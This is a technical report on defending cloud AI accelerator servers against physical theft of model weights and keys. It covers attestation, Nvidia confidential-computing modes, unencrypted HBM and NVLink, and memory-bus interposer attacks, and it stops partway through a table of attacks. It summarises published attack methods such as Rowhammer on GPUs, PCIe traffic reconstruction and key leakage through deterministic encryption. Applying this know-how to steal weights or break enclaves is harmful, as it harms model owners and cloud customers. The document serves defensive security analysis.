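# Protecting AI Accelerator Servers in Cloud Data Centres Against Physical Data Theft

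## What an AI server holds and who can reach it

An AI accelerator server is a computer built around accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Cloud companies install thousands of these servers in data centres and rent them to customers, who use them to train models or run finished ones (inference). Most work on the security of such machines concerns attacks over a network. In physical data theft, a person instead uses their hands or instruments on the machine itself to read its memory, tap its links, open its chips, record its emissions or alter its hardware.

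The most valuable thing such a person can take is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, data and expertise (reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), whereas a thief with a copy of the weights needs only hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Customer data come next, including prompts, documents, medical records and private training sets. The cryptographic keys that protect the weights and customer data have no value in themselves, but stealing them is often the easiest way to get at both.

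### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data are at rest when they are stored on a drive, in transit when they move over a link, and in use while a processor works on them. Encryption protects data at rest and in transit well, because nobody needs to read them while they are stored or moving. Protecting data in use is harder. An ordinary processor computes on unencrypted numbers, so the data must be decrypted first and are then readable somewhere in the machine.

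The usual way to protect code and data from a machine's operator and its system software is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep them secret. The common name for this technique is confidential computing. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this term (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine run inside a CPU's TEE. For AI work, the TEE has to cover the accelerator as well as the CPU. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, names two ways to do this in its paper on confidential inference. The accelerator can support it natively, or a CPU enclave can be bridged to the accelerator.

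A customer at the other end of a network cannot see whether a TEE is really there. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it has loaded, fills that gap. It depends on a root of trust, the small component whose keys and first code all later checks rely on. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key into the root of trust and publishes a certificate for it.
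2. As the server starts, each stage computes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the next piece of software before running it.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the fingerprints.
4. The customer checks the signature and the fingerprints, and only then sends the key that unlocks the data.

An attestation signature covers a machine's identity and software. It doesn't show who is standing next to the rack or whether somebody has clipped a device to the memory, so it doesn't prove that the machine is safe, although people sometimes assume it does. Anyone who extracts the private key can also use it to sign anything.

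### From the drive to the accelerator and out again

Before a server runs a large language model, the model's weights are stored on a drive. Guo and Tomlinson describe storage in layers, with cheap bulk storage elsewhere in the building and fast flash drives (NVMe) inside the server for data it will need soon. The drives hold weight files, training data, logs and checkpoints. Checkpoints are snapshots of a half-trained model that save weeks of work when a machine fails. Operators normally encrypt all this data. RAND includes best-effort encryption of weights even in the lowest of its security levels, and at the next level it calls for every key to be kept in a dedicated key management system.

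To load the model, the CPU commonly reads the file, decrypts it and places it in host memory, the removable modules next to the CPU. Host memory also holds customers' prompts and the replies, along with the keys that unlocked the drive and those that protect current network sessions. On an ordinary server, the modules hold these data in plaintext. Recent server CPUs from Intel and AMD can encrypt what they write to memory, a feature that confidential virtual machines depend on, but the operator has to switch it on. Data in the CPU's registers and caches are always readable, because the CPU encrypts data only when they leave the chip.

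The weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator over PCIe, the general-purpose link between a processor and its add-on devices. Most of the model crosses once, at loading, while prompts and outputs cross for as long as the service runs. The PCIe standard includes optional link encryption, which most systems do not use, but the confidential modes of recent accelerators encrypt the data they send over this link.

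The accelerator keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips inside its own package. HBM also holds the intermediate results that the model stores for each conversation or, in training, the gradients, which are the corrections applied to the weights. All of this is normally in plaintext. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the best-defended AI facilities, therefore calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and the accelerator's memory.

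HBM does have one physical advantage over host memory. It is in the same package as the accelerator, so there is no module to pull out and no exposed connector to tap. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on neural-network hardware, divides them into attacks on parts outside the chip, attacks on the chip itself, and circuits that a saboteur adds during design or manufacture. HBM doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two categories, because it is outside the accelerator chip but inside its package. Some published threat models for GPUs treat it as being as trustworthy as the chip, on the assumption that nobody can snoop on a bus inside the package. That assumption may not hold against a laboratory that specialises in opening packages. Speed is probably another reason HBM is not encrypted. Any cipher would have to keep up with the data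 rate between each accelerator and its HBM, which VentureBeat gives as about 8 terabytes per second in Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 systems and about 22 in the later Rubin generation.

Large models do not fit in one accelerator, so operators split them over several and connect them with dedicated links such as Nvidia's NVLink, which moves 1.8 terabytes per second per accelerator in the same Blackwell systems. The links carry mostly partial results during inference, but training traffic includes gradients and updated parameters, so someone who recorded enough of it would have much of the model. These links are also usually unencrypted outside the confidential modes.

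The network card connects the server to the rest of the cluster and, through gateways, to customers. Customers' traffic normally arrives encrypted, but traffic between servers travels over InfiniBand or RoCE (which runs over Ethernet), and neither protocol encrypts its contents unless the operator adds encryption. Both protocols let a card read and write another machine's memory directly, without the CPU handling each transfer.

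The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart and repair the server remotely, even when the main operating system has failed. It holds no weights, but according to Guo and Tomlinson it can change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots. They also report that researchers have found ways to steal its credentials and to move from it into the host. An intruder in the controller reads little data directly but can influence what the server runs next.

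On a server with default settings, then, the weights are ciphertext on the drive and plaintext almost everywhere afterwards.

### A terabyte of weights and 32 bytes of key

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte (8 bits), has weights that fill 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. A strong modern encryption key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so the weights are about 31 billion times as large as the key.

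That ratio determines which thefts are practical. Over a network connection of 10 gigabits per second, an attacker could copy the whole model out of the building in about 13 minutes. Through a faint leak that yields only 1,000 correct bits per second, such as a fluctuation in power draw, copying the weights would take about 250 years, but copying the key would take a quarter of a second.

Published assessments are consistent with this arithmetic. RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel (information that escapes through a physical effect of computation), and says the realistic use of one is to steal a decryption key. Lee and colleagues write that a model contains far more secret data than the 128-bit or 256-bit keys that side-channel researchers have traditionally targeted, and that an accelerator's many parallel calculations also obscure the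 signal. In IAPS's policy report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich call weights uniquely defensible because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation.

All of that applies to weights in plaintext. If the weights are encrypted, a thief who already has the file, from a discarded drive or a poorly guarded backup, needs only the key. With 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, the key is infeasible to guess, but the thief may be able to steal it, because it has to be present in a working machine whenever that machine decrypts the weights. A popular defence is to cap how fast data may leave the systems that hold the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly over whether such caps work and what they cost. Even if a cap can stop the theft of a terabyte of weights, one loose enough to allow any useful traffic will let a 32-byte key through.

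### Five kinds of physical attacker

"Physical access" covers very different situations, depending on whether the machine is running, whether the attacker also controls its software, and how much time the attacker has.

A thief who steals a part can examine it for as long as they like, but it is no longer powered. RAND cites a data facility in Chicago where robbers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. Drives are even easier to get from the waste if the owner throws them away without wiping or shredding them. Encryption at rest is the main protection against this attacker, as long as the key was not stored on the part.

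A technician alone with a rack for a few minutes has access to a live machine with data in use, but has no time to open a chip. The technician can still leave something behind. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Such a recorder captures the password when a legitimate user later types it. RAND concludes more generally that encryption alone does not keep data from an attacker with physical access.

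The cloud operator has the machine indefinitely and controls its software. It can restart a customer's workload as often as an experiment requires, choose which machine the workload runs on, change the firmware and leave measuring equipment in the rack for months without raising suspicion. Confidential computing is supposed to exclude this attacker, who is also the hardest to exclude physically. Even if the company is honest, a small group of its administrators could carry out the attack, or a government could order the company to do so. RAND warns that its estimates mostly assume a foreign intelligence service working in secret, and that organisations have a much harder time against a local service using state power on home soil. Guo and Tomlinson also describe a dilemma among customers, model owners and operators, each of whom needs protection from the others.

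A supplier can tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre, using factory tools to alter a circuit board or its firmware more neatly than any intruder could on site. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich raise the same concern about cables, cooling and power equipment. However, someone who tampers with a part in a factory may not know which customer will get it, and still needs a way to get the data out.

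A state's agents can take any of these positions, or several at once. RAND repeats a press account of Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attackers set up front companies and compromised five vendors to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant. A state can also use open force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Locks and guards are not enough against such a raid, so protection depends on whether the machines can erase their secrets in time.

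### Rowhammer, a physical fault that needs no visit

In this report, an attack is physical if it requires a person, or a device that a person has planted or altered, to be at the hardware at some point. An attack that needs only software is remote. Rowhammer is remote because the attacker only runs a program, even though the fault it causes is physical. Ordinary memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. When a program activates one row repeatedly at high speed, charge leaks from the cells in the next row, and some of their bits flip.

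*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on a graphics processor (GPU) by a program with no special privileges. The program arranged for the GPU's page tables, the lists that determine which memory each program may touch, to sit beside memory rows it could hammer. A flipped bit then redirected one of the program's own entries to a page table, which let the program rewrite its permissions and read or change any of the GPU's memory. The researchers extracted secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library, leaked a language model's weights, and then took full control of the host computer.

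The result is limited because the card was an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, which sits outside the processor's package, and its error correction was off. Lin and colleagues write that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the server GPUs that use HBM. However, they found two cloud providers renting out such cards with error correction off by default, presumably because error correction can slow the card by up to 10 per cent and takes about 6 per cent of its memory. They also read Nvidia's security notice as suggesting that several later generations may be affected.

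Rowhammer is a remote attack by the definition above. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who flip the same kind of memory bits with lasers or electromagnetic pulses, and those attacks are physical because someone has to bring the equipment to the server. The definition separates the two because guards, cages and tamper seals help considerably against a laser but do nothing against Rowhammer. A planted device counts as a physical attack even if it sends stolen data over the network for years. Reading a chip's power use through its own monitoring software, which researchers have also done, counts as a remote attack.

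### RAND's attackers and security levels

Attackers differ in how much they can spend as well as in where they are. RAND grades what they can spend in five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels. For example, a system at SL3 should withstand attackers up to OC3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full. The figures are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

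| Capacity | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have fewer means but real access | SL3 |
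| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The technician from the earlier example belongs in OC3 because they are an insider, even if they have no money. A state at OC5 can recruit that technician. The table therefore does not rank the five kinds of physical attacker, and a defence has to account for both what the attacker can touch and who is funding them.

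RAND based the levels on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and had the experts rate how feasible each was for attackers of each capacity. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, especially about side channels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everybody, while others doubted that any system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement, saying that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers and that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system thwarts most of its attackers. Confidential computing first appears as a measure at SL4.

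AI developers have adopted the scale in their safety policies, sometimes loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could give some help with weapons of mass destruction. The developer reasons that the groups who would gain most from such a model probably could not carry out an OC3 theft. It also says that it follows RAND's goals and principles rather than the concrete measures, so readers can infer from the SL 2 label which attackers it has in mind, but not which protections it has installed.

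In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. A non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI developers has since drafted a standard (Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) that adds SL5 requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and features inside chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

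RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that operators can build SL5 facilities now with proven technology. The design assumes purpose-built sites that only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted physical access. An ordinary cloud data centre, where customers bring their own software and technicians replace parts every day, meets none of those conditions.

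## What confidential computing on accelerators protects

Customers who rent a server in an ordinary cloud data centre have no say over who works near it, so they depend on the hardware to stop the operator from reading their data. Nvidia's H100, part of its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential computing mode, which Nvidia has extended in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. The GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine, running on an Intel or AMD CPU, to hold the data before they reach the GPU and to check the GPU's identity.

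Nvidia has published only outlines of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by its closed-source software and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its software allowed only one at a time in a confidential virtual machine.

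### How the GPU starts

The operator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the card, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then goes through secure boot, in which each piece of firmware runs only if it has a valid Nvidia signature. Three small processors inside the GPU start one after another. The first, the Foundation Security Processor, checks the firmware of the second, the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. This check is needed because the driver supplies that firmware from unprotected host memory, where the operator could have swapped it. The Secure Processor starts last. It decrypts incoming data, wipes memory and probably also produces the attestation report.

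Next, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret through SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a value computed from a private number and combines the value it receives with its own private number. Both get the same secret, which an eavesdropper on the link cannot compute. From this secret, an H100 and its driver derive 44 keys: six for the System Processor, six for the Secure Processor and 32 for the copy engines that move bulk data. Each copy engine has separate keys for each direction of transfer, and for user programs and the driver.

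The GPU also blocks outside access to most of its HBM. In normal operation, the host can read GPU memory and control registers through address windows on PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from the protected part of memory, called the compute protected region, and from most registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the register window. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero, so an attacker cannot tell a hidden register from an absent one. However, 1,042 positions returned values, and Nvidia has not documented the contents of all of them.

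Once a computing core in the GPU has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside that region. Data leave through engines that encrypt them. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that confidential mode disables the debugging port and the performance counters, and restricts the baseboard management controller to basic readings about the card's health.

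### How the GPU proves its identity

A Diffie-Hellman exchange hides the secret but does not show who is at the other end. Nvidia therefore burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, so that the GPU can prove its identity. At start-up, the GPU combines a fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. The fused private key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the report.

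A verifier, which can run inside the confidential virtual machine, then does the following:

1. It follows five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one.
2. It asks Nvidia's servers whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It checks the signature on the report, which contains 64 records with fingerprints of firmware and settings.
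4. It compares the fingerprints with the values Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware version.

If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state, which allows programs to run. Secure boot alone would not be enough, because it shows only that Nvidia signed the firmware. The attestation report also identifies the firmware version.

The attestation result still depends on Nvidia, which issues the certificates and publishes the reference values. The attestation report also does not prove that the GPU is in the same server as the CPU. The TEE.fail attack exploited this gap by using the attestation of a genuine GPU in another server.

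### How data cross PCIe

The GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so data pass through a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that the virtual machine and the GPU can both access. The operator can read this buffer too, so the driver encrypts weights in private memory before copying them into it. The GPU's copy engine then fetches the ciphertext over PCIe and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results return through the same steps in reverse.

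The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It combines the key with a 96-bit value that changes for every message, so the same data produce different ciphertext each time. It also attaches a tag computed with the key. If someone alters the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. The receiver keeps its own count of messages, so it also rejects old messages that an attacker resends.

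Confidential computing protects the contents of a message, but Gu and colleagues found that the surrounding information had weaker protection. They identified six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Traffic | What the protection covers | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the System Processor | Contents of commands and replies | Queue headers, in plaintext; changing them could reorder, repeat or skip commands |
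| Memory transfers through the System Processor | Contents | Timing, which separates 4,096-byte transfers from those of 256 bytes or less |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Automatic movement of memory between CPU and GPU | Memory addresses and operations | Queue pointers and completion signals of the channel that sets this up |
| Wiping of freed memory | Integrity of the commands | The commands themselves, and completion signals that the host could alter |
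| CUDA programs, including model weights | Unknown | Unknown, because Nvidia's software is closed |

Gu and colleagues did not obtain any weights, prompts or keys through these gaps. The gaps mostly reveal activity, such as when the GPU receives a command and sometimes the command's type. The wiping signals look more serious, because a false one could mislead the driver about whether the GPU has finished erasing old data. The researchers did not show an attack that recovers data this way. They trace the problem to the Secure Processor, which can decrypt but not encrypt, so it sends its replies unprotected.

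The CUDA traffic matters most to a thief, but the researchers could observe it least. They saw Nvidia's software fetch the copy engines' keys and call standard encryption functions, but had to infer the rest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a later test that moved 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to its host while counting calls to the decryption function. Those calls handled 8.44 gibibytes in total, which is consistent with the GPU having encrypted all the bulk data. The count doesn't cover the small messages that start and configure each computation.

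### Whether HBM is encrypted

"Protected memory" can mean memory that is access-controlled, encrypted, or both. Under access control, hardware checks each request and rejects those from unauthorised software or devices, but access control alone leaves plaintext in the memory cells. Encrypted memory holds ciphertext, and the key stays inside the processor. Encryption therefore still hides the contents from an attacker who bypasses the request checks, for example by probing the wires between the processor and its memory. The private host memory of a confidential virtual machine has both protections.

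The H100 protects HBM with access control only. Published accounts conflict on Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that the Blackwell B100 introduced encryption for both HBM and NVLink. It gives no source for this and reports tests only on an H100, since no cloud company then offered the B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that HBM holds plaintext on both Hopper and Blackwell, because encrypting every memory access would slow the GPU too much. This paper isn't fully reliable either, since it describes NVLink as encrypted in both generations, while Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Hopper leaves it unencrypted.

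The white paper does not explicitly say whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. Nvidia updated it for Blackwell in August 2025, and it describes two improvements in detail: encrypted NVLink and a more direct form of PCIe encryption. Leaving out HBM encryption would be odd if Blackwell had such a valuable feature. One loosely worded sentence does mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". This could refer to data stored in HBM, but it could equally refer to data entering and leaving it, the only GPU encryption that the white paper explains. Asad and Grunseid also write that weights remain encrypted in GPU memory, but they relied on Nvidia's guarantee and did not audit it.

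The small slowdown in confidential mode is weak evidence that Blackwell GPUs leave data in HBM unencrypted. Generating text with a language model involves spending much of the time reading HBM, yet confidential mode typically slows a well-configured Blackwell GPU by only about 1 per cent. A fast enough cipher in the memory controller might produce the same result. Overall, the data in HBM is probably plaintext, and a customer worried about attackers who can open chip packages should assume it is unless Nvidia states otherwise.

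The same doubt applies to Rubin. Nvidia's technical overview of the Vera Rubin rack lists four mechanisms for securing the whole system, which cover device trust, PCIe, the links between CPUs and GPUs, and the links among GPUs. It does not list HBM encryption. Nvidia also promises on its product page to protect GPU memory, but access control alone would meet that promise.

On Rubin, programs can treat HBM and the CPU's memory modules as one pool. When a program moves the stored state of a conversation from HBM to those modules, the data leave the GPU package, and their secrecy depends on how the CPU protects its memory.

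Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a software measure for protecting model weights in plaintext HBM. It shuffles the weights and scatters them across memory, so that someone who copies the raw contents gets fragments without the map of their locations and order. They present this as a way to make theft harder rather than impossible, since anyone who also obtains the map can reassemble the weights.

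### What a recording of PCIe traffic reveals

PCIe traffic can be read without opening a chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that engineers routinely test new hardware with bus analysers, which connect between a host and a device and record everything that crosses the link.

Jain and colleagues describe Hermes, a 2021 attack that rebuilt neural networks from recorded PCIe packets alone, with no loss of accuracy. They explain that raw data can be enough because machine-learning software places weights in large continuous blocks and uses them in a predictable order, so an attacker can tell from the bytes where each layer begins and what shape it has. Gu and colleagues cite both Hermes and DeepSniffer, a 2020 method that learns to recognise a model's architecture from hints in hardware activity.

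Encryption defeats Hermes because the attack needs to read the packets. It is less effective against attacks that analyse traffic patterns, since the size and timing of transfers may remain visible. Gu and colleagues say only that encryption makes such analysis harder. Even if an attack of this kind recovers a model's architecture, the architecture is worth much less to a thief without the weights.

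Most weights cross PCIe only when they are loaded, but a cloud operator who has installed a recorder can restart the server to make them cross again.

Nvidia plans to replace bounce buffers with two linked standards. TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU to its trusted environment, so that the GPU can access private memory directly. IDE encrypts the PCIe traffic in hardware, including control information. Software, which can miss some data, would then no longer have to decide what to encrypt. Blackwell GPUs were designed for this, but support has arrived slowly. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux received its first support for PCIe link encryption only in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid still found bounce buffers in use with a later driver that June.

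### Links between accelerators

A model spread over several GPUs also sends data over NVLink, and here the generations differ most.

Hopper GPUs have a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches between them, to one customer. It encrypts traffic to the CPU but, for performance reasons, leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Other customers cannot access the links between the GPUs because they have no GPU in the server, but this does not protect the links from physical probing. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who could intercept the links or switches might read or alter the data.

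Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. This also allows separate confidential groups to share a server's switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes how a server with Blackwell B300 GPUs can be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The operator's software still manages the switches, so customers depend on it to keep the connections running. Rubin extends NVLink encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs.

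| Generation | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted through bounce buffers | Unencrypted | Access-controlled plaintext |
| Blackwell | Encrypted through bounce buffers; hardware designed for TDISP and IDE | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Access-controlled; accounts of encryption conflict |
| Rubin | Nvidia lists encryption for PCIe and the direct CPU link | Encrypted, up to 72 GPUs | No encryption in Nvidia's list |

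Other companies' accelerators are harder to compare. In 2025 Chrapek and colleagues described Nvidia's as the only accelerator TEE then entering large-scale use. AMD documents SEV-TIO, which lets its server CPUs admit a device to a confidential virtual machine, but the accelerator has to support the same protocols. Amazon Web Services said in 2024 that it planned an encrypted path from Nitro Enclaves, its isolated virtual machines, to its Trainium2 accelerators. In 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs models on its TPUs within what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Amazon and Google both design these chips and run the clouds that offer them, so a customer who distrusts the operator has no separate manufacturer to vouch for the hardware.

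### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai measured how confidential mode affects performance on a server with eight Blackwell B200s. They ran each workload with the mode on and off, using the same machine and disks.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, patched software | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
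| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large penalty in the fourth row comes from a scheduling problem. After each step, the GPU sends the new piece of text back to the CPU. Serving software normally overlaps this transfer with the next step, but in confidential mode the transfer blocks further work, which leaves the GPU idle. At the heaviest load tested, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 per cent. A software patch moves the transfer to a separate worker and removes most of the loss.

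Each submission of work to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because the command has to pass through an encrypted channel. One common serving program made about 185 submissions per step, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds. Programs can avoid most of this delay by recording many operations and submitting them together.

With several GPUs, encrypted NVLink becomes the main source of slowdown. It reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent and made small writes about four times slower. Training slows more than text generation because the GPUs exchange data constantly. The eight-GPU model in the table also lost about 14 per cent of its performance when its replies were short, since processing a prompt involves more communication than generating a long answer.

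PCIe transfers slow down the most, but mainly while the model loads. Asad and Grunseid report encrypted speeds of about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory would take between 18 and 52 seconds instead of about 4. They did not measure attestation time or the overhead for traffic between servers.

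Nvidia's own figures are similar. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives "up to 98%" of normal performance as its headline figure, and reports throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues had earlier measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent on a single H100 with a much smaller model. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to leave the protection off for well-configured text generation, although it still slows training noticeably.

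### The physical attacks Nvidia excludes

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode should withstand software attacks, replayed data, old software versions and "basic physical attacks", by which they mean interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR, the usual type of host memory. They exclude denial of service, because an operator can always cut the power. They also exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but don't define the term or explain why they exclude them.

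Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who open the package to probe its internal connections or HBM, arguing that dense wiring and protective layers make this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This assumption is reasonable for a technician with a few minutes at a rack, but weaker for a cloud operator or a state, which can afford to ruin many GPUs and load the same model onto a replacement.

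It is less obvious whether several other attacks are covered. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe includes a technician who removes a GPU or installs altered firmware. Secure boot should reject the firmware, and a reset destroys the session keys. Confidential computing mode does not protect data on Hopper's NVLink, which travel in plaintext and can be probed without opening the chip package. The white paper's discussion of side channels covers the management controller, the debugging port and the performance counters, but does not mention power draw or electromagnetic emissions.

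Nvidia's promise to protect data in DDR memory also depends on the CPU vendor. Once the CPU writes the weights or the PCIe session keys to host memory, only Intel's or AMD's memory encryption protects them from an interposer.

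## Reading and altering traffic on the host memory bus

Unlike an accelerator's HBM, host memory sits on removable modules in open sockets. The wires between each module and the CPU, called the memory bus, carry commands, addresses and data. An attacker can plug a device called an interposer into a socket, then plug the module into the interposer, so that the module's traffic passes through it.

In passive interposition, the device only copies the signals to a recorder, and the attacker analyses the recording later. In active interposition, the device changes what the memory module receives. It may redirect an access to a different address, or it may replay old data so that the CPU reads an earlier value instead of the current one. Encryption defends against observation. To resist alteration, a server also needs integrity (assurance that nobody has changed or moved the data) and freshness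 (assurance that the data read back are the latest written).

The published attacks target three TEEs. TDX is Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. Intel's older SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. The current server versions of all three use deterministic encryption for host memory.

### Why equal data give equal ciphertext

The CPU encrypts memory in blocks of 128 bits with the standard cipher AES. If it used AES alone, equal blocks would produce equal ciphertext everywhere in memory. It therefore mixes in a second value, the tweak T, which differs from one address to the next. Intel's method, AES-XTS, works as follows:

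C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext block, C is the ciphertext, and E_K1 is AES encryption with the key K1. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which gives 1 at each bit where two blocks differ. The CPU calculates T from the block's physical address and a second key, K2. AMD uses a closely related mode called AES-XEX.

Both keys stay the same while a virtual machine runs, so T depends only on the address. The formula has no term for the time or the number of writes, so writing the same P to the same address twice produces the same C. At a different address, T changes and so does C. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) identifies T's dependence on the address alone as a major root cause of the recent attacks.

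Decryption reverses the formula:

P = D_K1(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Decryption produces some output for any ciphertext C. If an attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its original address, it decrypts to the old data. Ciphertext from a different address, or made with a different key, decrypts to random-looking noise. Unless the CPU has a separate integrity check, it cannot distinguish the old data or the noise from a legitimate value.

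A toy example shows what an observer can learn without any key. Suppose a program processes a secret number four bits at a time. Four bits have 16 possible values, so the program first prepares a table of 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15, each at its own address. Anyone could calculate these entries. As the program writes them in order, the attacker records 16 unreadable ciphertexts, c0 to c15. The next four secret bits are 1011, which is binary for 11, so the program reads entry 11. The bus carries c11 again, because neither the data nor the address has changed. The attacker finds c11 in the list and now knows the four bits. After 64 such look-ups, the attacker has a complete 256-bit secret.

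In this simple case the address would have revealed the answer anyway, because CPUs do not encrypt addresses. Careful cryptographic software is therefore "constant-time", which means, among other things, that it accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. It might read all 16 entries every time and copy the one it needs to a fixed working location. Deterministic encryption undermines this precaution, because the ciphertext at that location still takes one of 16 values, depending on which entry the program copied.

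The method only works on data with few possible values. A 128-bit block of model weights holds 16 one-byte parameters and could have up to 2¹²⁸ values, far too many for an attacker to list. A key has just as many possible values, but programs process it in small pieces that an attacker can recognise one by one. A passive attacker will therefore usually target keys.

### Six experiments

In all six experiments below, the researchers controlled some of the server's system software as well as its hardware.

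| Attack | Kind | Target | Equipment cost | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | Passive, addresses only | Intel SGX, DDR4 | $170,000 to buy one analyser; others from $6,500 a month | Interposer fitted before start-up; altered SGX driver | Most of the sensitive data in two programs |
| BadRAM (2024) | Active, redirecting | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Altered memory module; host software | Access to protected memory |
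| WireTap (2025) | Passive | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Interposer; host software | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Active, redirecting | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | About $50 | Brief visit; host software | Plaintext of SGX memory; broken SEV-SNP attestation |
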